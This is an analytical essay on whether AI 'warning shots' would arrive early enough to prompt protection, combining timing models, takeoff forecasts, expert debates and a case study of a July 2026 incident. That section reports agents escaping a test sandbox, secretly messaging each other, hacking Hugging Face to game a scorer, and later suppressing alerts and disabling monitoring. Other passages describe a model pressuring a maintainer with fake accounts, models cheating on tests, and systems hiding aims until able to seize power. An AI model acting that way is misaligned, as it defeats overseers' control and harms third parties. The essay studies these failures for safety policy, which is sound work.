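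| Years between survivable and decisive AI (T) | Response time in years (R) | Disasters a year (λ) | Chance of timely protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 59% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 68% |

If there is one disaster a year and a society has only a year to learn, responding faster has a limited benefit. Cutting the response time from two years to three months raises the chance of learning in time from zero to 20 per cent, but even an instant response would raise it only to 26 per cent. The main difficulty is then that a useful disaster probably won't happen within the year.

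The last row of the table gives a much more hopeful result because it assumes that disasters depend on what AI can do, not on how much time passes. On that assumption, a society that would have had five disasters in five years would also have five if the same progress took one year. This is partly plausible, because each new ability brings new ways for things to go wrong. But accidents also depend on how many people use a system and for how long. If a company replaces a model after six weeks with a much stronger one, or uses it only for its own research, many of the accidents it could have caused will never happen, and the public may not hear of the others. The true rate probably lies between one set by time and one set by ability, but nobody has measured it.

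The model also treats each disaster separately. In practice a society may ignore two disasters and respond to the third, as seems to have happened with power cuts. That would make timely protection less likely than in the model when time is short.

### How fast the takeoff might be

Estimates of how quickly AI will improve have changed considerably in 2026. Much of the debate concerns a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered whether this loop could make progress keep accelerating. New ideas get harder to find, but they concluded from past improvements in algorithms that the loop could overcome this. Two other things might slow the loop: training a system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas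 often takes a lot of computing power. Eth and Davidson found possible ways around both but did not show that these would work.

There is now some direct evidence that the loop has started. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

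The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains why a doubling would matter so much. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If software accounts for the whole speed-up, it must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better software comes from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, software progress grows only with the square root of the work, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about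 ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. If better models speed up the researchers further, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

Each step in this calculation magnifies any error in the one before. If overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of two, squaring it would give about two rather than at least four.

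The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the faster estimate seriously. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. That surprise is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but it also suggests that the forecasts may change again.

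The same group had been more cautious in February. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the year would stretch to about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Other people still expect more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was long the best-known advocate of a slower takeoff. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes his earlier view that advances would be small and that each would be widely used before the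 next. But Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says that Christiano recently gave only a 40 per cent chance to a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This is second-hand, but a 40 per cent chance of several years' notice would be substantial.

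### Response times against takeoff estimates

None of these forecasts is an estimate of T. They mostly cover the time from now, or from the automation of research, until AI is vastly superhuman. T starts when AI can first cause a survivable disaster, and it may already have started. It ends at what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point may come before anyone can see that AI has taken over, so people could still be drafting rules when it is too late for them to have any effect.

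Someone deciding what to do today, though, needs to know how much time is left for a new disaster to prompt protection. The table combines three possible amounts of remaining time with response times from the past 25 years, again assuming one disaster a year and a 30 per cent chance that each one prompts the right response.

| Past response | Response time | 1 year left | 18 months left | 5 years left |
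|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting by pipeline owners | 3 weeks | 25% | 35% | 77% |
| Temporary cockpit locks | 5 months | 16% | 28% | 75% |
| Reinforced cockpit doors | 19 months | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| Binding grid standards | 46 months | 0 | 0 | 30% |

If the faster forecasts are right, only the quickest responses could work, and a disaster would probably not prompt them in time. If five disasters came in the one remaining year, a response as fast as the cockpit locks would have a 58 per cent chance of being ready, but the doors and the grid standards would still be too late. With five years left, even a response as slow as the doors would have a more than 50 per cent chance of being ready.

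AI companies might act faster than airlines or power companies did. They can withdraw a model or change its instructions in days, while airlines needed steel doors certified and fitted to thousands of aircraft. But a fast response may not give much protection. The three-week pipeline rule mostly required reporting, which doesn't stop an attack. Finding out why an AI system behaved badly, and whether a correction worked, may also take much longer than installing the correction.

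### Whether the protection would hold against a stronger system

In the timing model, protection counts as adequate once it is in place. That makes sense for a cockpit door, because the next hijacker will be about as strong as the last. It may not make sense for AI, because a system that arrives a year after a disaster may be far more capable than the one that caused it.

Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from weak systems would carry over to stronger ones. Developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope it behaves the same way in dangerous ones. A problem they fix in a weak system may return in a stronger one. Other problems may not appear until a system can do something new, such as deceive its developers about its goals or overpower them. He guesses that deception will appear about midway through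 these problems, though he says he doesn't know their real order. If so, around half of them will show up only after systems have begun to deceive.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often blurs two claims. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky does say that weaker systems can provide information, so the two disagree about how much of that information would still apply on the critical try.

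*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors that worked and the many crews that came home. It also argues that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. A commenter on the post replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because at some point failures become fatal and people can no longer observe and learn from them, so whatever developers learned before that point has to work after it.

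Gradual progress can't let a society learn from a fatal failure, but it can make the last untested step small. If each system is only slightly stronger than the one before, most of what worked on the old one will probably work on the new one. The size of the step depends on how quickly AI improves while people are responding. If progress is twice as fast as before, a protection that takes 19 months to install has to handle as much progress as used to take 38 months.

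The timing model can include this doubt. Suppose there is an even chance that all the protections people develop against weaker systems fail against a much stronger one, for the same reason. The 68 per cent in the most hopeful case with one year then falls to 34 per cent, and no number of earlier disasters could raise it above 50. If each response independently had an even chance of holding, the figure would be 43 per cent, and further disasters would continue to raise it. Varied defences are therefore worth more than repeated corrections of the same kind.

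Some responses delay a stronger system, so they don't have to hold against it. If a disaster happened six months before decisive AI and the right protection took 19 months, a 13-month pause in development would close the gap, provided that the pause covered everyone close to the front and people used the time to build the protection. A society in that position needs only a postponement, so the pause would help despite Yudkowsky's objection that a pause by the leading companies only postpones the danger, since other developers would catch up unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

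A pause also has a response time. As with the pipeline rule, that time would probably be much shorter if officials already had the legal power to order one.

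## Whether advanced AI would give a usable warning

The timing model relies on assumed values for how often survivable AI disasters happen and what share of them prompt the right response. People disagree about both. Some expect many visible failures before anything irreversible happens, while others think the most dangerous systems will show no sign of danger until it is too late. Even a clear failure may not lead anyone to fix the right problem.

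### What counts as a warning shot

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an event short of the final catastrophe that sharply raises concern about it. People disagree about how bad the event has to be. A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for global catastrophes and calls milder events "warning signs", which can include a persuasive book. *Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) requires only that an AI system publicly show that its goals are misaligned. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* requires that the event make more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development.

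The last definition is open to an objection Gwern raises in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot is only promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Birkland had the same problem with focusing events, so he called them "potential" until he could see their effects. We can likewise ask separately whether AI systems will fail in public and whether people will respond well.

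Informal forecasts show why the chance of a warning should be estimated separately from the chance that it would help. One forecaster gave a 12 per cent chance to an event about as sudden as 11 September and at least a tenth as deadly. Another, using a looser definition, gave 75 per cent. But the second forecaster put the chance that warning shots would turn a coming catastrophe into a good outcome at less than 1 per cent, because someone would also need a plan that would work and the influence to carry it out.

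### Why the most dangerous systems might give no warning

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument against expecting a clear signal. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody responded, and a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time.

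Yudkowsky thinks that people in a group try to look calm while checking whether anyone else is worried, and so reassure one another. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky argues that there will be signs AGI is coming, but no equivalent of a fire alarm that lets people act on those signs without fear of looking foolish.

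He supports this with two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Progress in AI is also hard to interpret. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned both that computers had improved and that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

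The essay is mainly about how people would know that AGI was close, so it doesn't show that accidents won't happen first. Part of it is also out of date, because forecasters now openly say that AGI may be a year or two away. Yudkowsky expected people to find that embarrassing to say until almost the end. One reader added that people obey fire alarms partly because they practiced fire drills at school, so a society might be able to agree beforehand which signs it will act on.

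A capable system might also hide its aims. If it wanted power and knew that people would shut it down for trying to seize it, its best course would be to behave well until it could win. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." If so, any disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. They also point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the danger might not grow in proportion to ability.

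### Why many smaller failures are likely

Christiano expects AI systems to fail on a large scale in ways that look malicious. He has suggested that AI employees will embezzle money, AI assistants will threaten their users and AI soldiers will desert. Most systems would behave well most of the time, but there would be a scandal every so often.

Christiano doubts others' claim that almost every AI will be either too weak to frighten anyone or clever enough to take over. Many people who could never take over a country could still kill a lot of people. He gave only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems would all want to take over the world, which would make a failed attempt the only frightening event anyone could see.

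The outcome he thinks more likely is only partly reassuring. Suppose that 90 of every 100 misaligned systems misbehave as soon as they can, while the other ten wait for a better chance. If developers correct every failure they see, they will fix only the 90. AI will then seem much safer, though the other ten are still in use. The earlier failures help only if people conclude from them that other misaligned systems may remain hidden.

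But a misaligned system may not be able to wait. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives three reasons to doubt the old assumption that there would be no warning: developers change their models, the models' abilities are uneven, and takeoff may be slower. A system that expects its developers to retrain it might act early, before they change its goals, and one that excels at programming might still misjudge its chances. The break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that advanced systems can misbehave in public before they are able to take over.

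The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect ordinary business and regulation to correct most failures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a cautious reputation and the best safety results, and it did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulators made them bear the cost.

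Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time for this to work again, because they expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually and don't expect AI to become much more capable than people who use it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic also fits poorly with their view. Customers and regulators also can't judge a model that a company uses only for its own research the way they can judge a car on public roads.

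The two sides are partly describing different systems. Weak and moderately capable systems will probably keep failing in public, as they already do. Their failures give little reason to expect a warning from the first system that could cause a decisive event.

### How people explain a failure away

Early failures may look too silly to take seriously. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. People found this funny because they knew it couldn't carry out the threats, and Microsoft treated it as a bug to fix. Gwern compares this to adults laughing when a small child threatens to kill them. The adults can laugh because nearly all children grow up to be decent, but nobody has similar grounds for confidence about AI.

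Yudkowsky and Soares list more recent signs, including models that cheated on programming problems and models that tried to escape their servers in laboratory tests. They think most people were unconcerned because each case had an innocent explanation, such as that the test was artificial or the model was playing a role. By the time a later model did the same thing more competently, people were used to it. NASA grew to accept foam strikes on the shuttle in much the same way.

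A deadly failure could be confusing too. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. When investigators find the real cause months later, much of the public has lost interest or doesn't believe them. Such an event would not meet Birkland's criterion that the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get such different news that they may not agree on what happened.

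Elmore concludes that advocates shouldn't wait for a disaster. She thinks it is callous to hope for one, and pointless unless people already understand enough to interpret it. ChatGPT had harmed nobody, but it was a warning shot for her because she knew enough about language and computing to be astonished that a machine could hold a conversation. Within months she left her job and started her organisation. Her experience is good evidence that preparation matters, but few people have her background. One reader replied that if policy changes mainly in short windows, advocates should also keep proposals and political contacts ready.

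Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that engineers could learn from AI accidents as investigators learn from plane crashes. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could identify the probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen, because its engineers understood every component. AI developers don't understand their models that well, so they retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

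There is a little evidence about what would convince sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise this to 1 per cent if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25 per cent after a series of AI failures that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The second increase may have been small because the sceptics expected the public to react strongly to such failures and so reduce the risk. The financial threshold was also fairly low, since the NotPetya cyberattack alone caused about $10 billion of damage.

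Officials could also track small failures as an indicator, as they did with avian influenza, instead of waiting for one large event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI proposed eight conditions a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action. The event has to be likely, and early enough to leave time for a response. It has to be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI, whether or not AI was responsible, and the event has to turn them against further AI development rather than make them want more. Advocates also need to have a well-developed policy ready.

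Several of these conditions resemble Birkland's. The most important additions are blame and backlash, where the researchers found problems with nearly every event they considered.

| Possible event | What might make it effective | What might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that someone caused with AI's help | Sudden, deadly and frightening | Investigators may never discover AI's role; governments may want more AI to develop vaccines |
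| AI in military command | Commanders see its power directly | Armies adopt it gradually and partly in secret, and want more of it |
| Armed robots used against civilians | Frightening pictures | People get used to robots in stages; blame may fall on the police or the manufacturer |
| Sudden leap in drone software | Could alarm defence officials | Officials may want the same software |
| AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Disrupts daily life; speed may reveal AI's involvement | Cyberattacks are familiar; a foreign attacker may get the blame |

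A pandemic caused with AI's help is the most surprising case of a disaster that could fail as a warning, since people so often give it as an example of one. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus made with AI's help might carry no trace of it. An AI company could search its records for the conversations involved, but it might not have kept them or might prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also divide the work among several accounts or use a model that runs on private computers.

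Military uses might increase demand for AI. About 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which processes battlefield data, and adding language models reportedly made targeting five times as fast. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, and its General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent. The public is unlikely to demand fewer military robots if it sees them being destroyed in place of soldiers being killed.

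Something similar could happen after a cyberattack. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted an operation in which its own model, Claude, had done most of the hacking. The company argued that the abilities used in the attack also make Claude crucial for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to respond similarly to a biological attack, by saying that the remedy is a smarter model that can recognise misuse.

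These responses are sometimes right. If the main danger is hackers, better defensive software does protect people. The backlash condition makes sense only if the right remedy is to restrain AI development, which fits the danger these researchers fear most but not every danger. Protection hasn't always required hostility to an industry. Congress, for example, strengthened cockpit doors without turning against air travel. The researchers also acknowledge that a series of smaller steps might work where no single event does.

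### COVID-19 as a practice run

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) treated the pandemic as a test of how governments respond to a warning shot. In early 2021 he had urged people in the effective altruism movement to campaign for better policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. One obvious target was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Few scientists do this work and no large industry depends on it, so restricting it should be much easier than restricting AI. Yet Soares judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

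Commenters objected that Soares was relying on one example. They said governments had acted on the Y2K computer bug, on asteroids and, through the American Nunn-Lugar programme, on insecure Soviet weapons. A British commenter said it had been fairly easy to influence pandemic policy. One of Soares's defenders answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

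Soares's example has since changed. In 2025, about five years after the pandemic began, President Trump issued an executive order restricting dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson writes in *Caring, the problem within* that the order came after 13 years of effort and a change of leadership at the National Institutes of Health, and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. COVID-19 is an imperfect test because nobody has established that research caused it, but it suggests that a disaster with a disputed cause may change policy too slowly to help in a fast takeoff.

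Soares's pessimism also doesn't account for politicians using a disaster to do something they already wanted. He and Yudkowsky later pointed out that the United States responded to 11 September partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one.

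### Why a disaster might not slow a race

Even leaders who understand a disaster perfectly may carry on. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, such as the United States and China, who are close to deploying AGI. In the simplest version, the first to deploy wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. Deployment costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs *each* rival D. Their expected payoffs are

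Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe harms both rivals whoever causes it. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels this term, so the advantage of deploying first is πV − I, which doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. After a warning shot, both rivals believe they would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 200.

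| Choice | Expected payoff if a catastrophe costs 200 | Expected payoff if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 30 | −130 |
| Let the rival deploy | −40 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 70 | 70 |

After the warning, both rivals expect to lose by deploying, but each still expects to lose more if the other deploys first. The warning can even speed up the race if each rival thinks its own system is safer. If a leader thinks the rival's system has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the advantage of deploying first rises from 90 before the warning to 170 after it.

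Tan concludes that a disaster will slow the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require developers to pay a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a deposit of more than 70 would remove the advantage of going first. Governments could also make the winner share the prize. If each rival got half, going first would bring only the extra cost of deployment.

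The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy. Suppose instead that there is an even chance the other rival waits too, and that both get zero if they wait. The expected payoff from waiting is then −20 if a catastrophe means a loss of 200, and −100 if it means a loss of 1,000. Deploying first is still better in the first case (30 against −20) but worse in the second (−130 against −100), so the warning would now stop the race. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race begins, also found that restraint can last if the feared loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

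A disaster might also show that a catastrophe is more likely, not only that it would be worse. That reduces the advantage of going first, but not by much. In the example, the advantage disappears only when the chance that the system is safe falls below 10 per cent.

### Whether leaders would act to save themselves

A more hopeful argument, from August 2026, is that comparisons with disasters such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 11 September attacks are misleading. Politicians could usually wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives weren't at stake. A single AI disaster could kill everyone, including them, and might come without a smaller one first. Leaders who understand this should treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. Governments recognised how destructive nuclear weapons could be before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World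 War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

The nuclear case shows that governments can take a theoretical danger seriously and spend heavily because of it. But the United States spent the money on building a bomb, partly for fear that Germany would get one first. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed international controls after Hiroshima but failed to agree on them. In 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two powers close to war. This history is much better evidence that governments can recognize a danger early than that they can show restraint early, and the near miss over Cuba seems to have helped bring about the test ban.

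The danger of nuclear weapons was also easier to agree on. The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (2025) notes that physicists concluded within months of the discovery of fission that it could produce a bomb, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky has argued that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could produce more and more wealth until it reaches some unknown size and destroys the world. A leader who stops AI development has to give up real benefits without knowing where the danger begins.

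Fear of death also isn't enough to make either rival stop in Tan's model, where both already take their own destruction into account. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't attack can expect peace to continue, so a more terrible war makes attacking less attractive. Leaders who fear for their lives therefore have a strong reason to seek an agreement on AI, but little reason to stop alone if they expect a rival to continue.

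One commenter on the August argument doubted that leaders or the public would reason their way to this fear, since people tend to change emotional beliefs only after something vivid happens. The commenter thought a convincing imaginary disaster might be enough. The nuclear case doesn't show whether it would be, because governments had already seen what the bomb did to two cities by the time they discussed controlling it.

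## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could attack computer systems. Some of the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data. No one had directed them to do this. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". The responses to it are an early test of whether an AI failure can lead to protection, as some earlier disasters did.

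METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why the break-in happened. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents (AI models working through a task by themselves) had done and reasoned. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

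Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had worked out the answers by cheating, but expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

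When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, it said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Someone who accepted that explanation might have concluded that the answers needed to be stored more securely. METR published a different explanation 36 days later. Its account also has limits, since some messages were missing and the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they said these agents were often unreliable.

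### How well it fits Birkland's definition

Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, is harmful or a sign of greater harm, is concentrated on a place or community, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time.

The break-in was sudden for people outside OpenAI. It lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). There had been signs inside the company for weeks. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May and that an internal team noticed this kind of activity later that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed.

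The break-in was also rare. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Smaller failures were more common. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

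The actual harm was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The break-in therefore meets this criterion mainly because it revealed a danger, as the comet that hit Jupiter did.

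The break-in harmed a single, identifiable victim, Hugging Face, but a similar attack could hit almost any organisation with computers on the internet. Nobody had to queue for petrol or boil their water, so most people had no personal reason to follow the story.

The last criterion fits only partly. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack only the day before, so it had little time to prepare an explanation, but it then had five weeks to prepare its full report.

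The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident during a test that July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute knew of no resulting harm. The public learned of the incident about three months after the test, so it fits the last criterion much less well than the break-in does.

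### What followed

The table measures time from 21 July, when the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible. It separates protection already in place from promises, litigation and talk.

| Date | Response | Time after disclosure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces new access controls and faster alerts | 5 days before | Protection |
| By 28 July | OpenAI tightens controls on its research systems and deactivates the unreleased model involved | Within 1 week | Protection |
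| By 26 August | OpenAI pauses some training and requires more monitoring | Within about 5 weeks | Protection, partly complete |
| September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development | 6–10 weeks | Talk |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | 10 weeks | Promise |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 17 weeks | Litigation |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | 19 weeks | Protection, temporary |
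| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders propose limits on AI abilities | 19 weeks | Talk |
| 31 December | Companies due to have internal safety teams and outside auditors | 23 weeks | Promise |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies due to have minimum standards for internal controls | 28 weeks | Promise |

OpenAI could respond quickly partly because it already had a suitable defence. It was using software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during much of their training, but had not applied it to this test. It now requires these checks whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The incident gave OpenAI a reason to use a solution that already existed, much as in Kingdon's account.

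OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the estimate benefits from hindsight because the company had improved the system using what it learned from the incident. The next failure may also look different. OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

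The White House accord covers more companies but is weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. The council that American power companies set up after the 1965 blackout was also voluntary.

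The companies agreed on dates only on 3 December, more than nine weeks after signing. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by the end of January. If the companies meet the January deadline for internal controls, the response time for those controls will be just over six months. That would be slightly slower than the temporary cockpit locks after 11 September, but much faster than the reinforced doors.

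California's lawsuit could eventually lead to binding requirements. The state is seeking a court order that OpenAI change its practices, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation of California's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Until a court rules or the two sides settle, the lawsuit puts legal pressure on OpenAI but doesn't require it to adopt any safeguards.

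Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay may still help if Anthropic makes lasting improvements during it, but it gives others very little extra time to prepare.

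On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). If companies adopted these limits, they would be a stronger measure than a six-week delay, but so far they are only a proposal.

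### Which responses the incident caused

The evidence that the break-in led to changes is strongest for the two companies involved. Hugging Face was repairing its own systems, and OpenAI described its new safeguards as a response to the incident. But OpenAI also cited the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so it might have introduced some of the safeguards anyway.

The lawsuit is also clearly connected to the break-in. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating OpenAI after the attack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable". Other states cited the break-in when they demanded more openness from the company. But the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, whereas OpenAI says it never intended to release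 the main model involved. The difference matters because a rule that covered only released products would miss a failure during internal testing.

The accord is harder to attribute. It includes a request that companies ensure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The Hugging Face attack was probably an important part of that run, but the later disclosures may have been necessary too. This would fit Kingdon's view that people may treat one accident as a fluke until another follows.

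The federal government had also begun to act before July. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials review new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) notes. Those reviews suggest some voluntary agreement was already likely. The accord's focus on unintended hacking by the models themselves looks more like a reaction to the summer's incidents.

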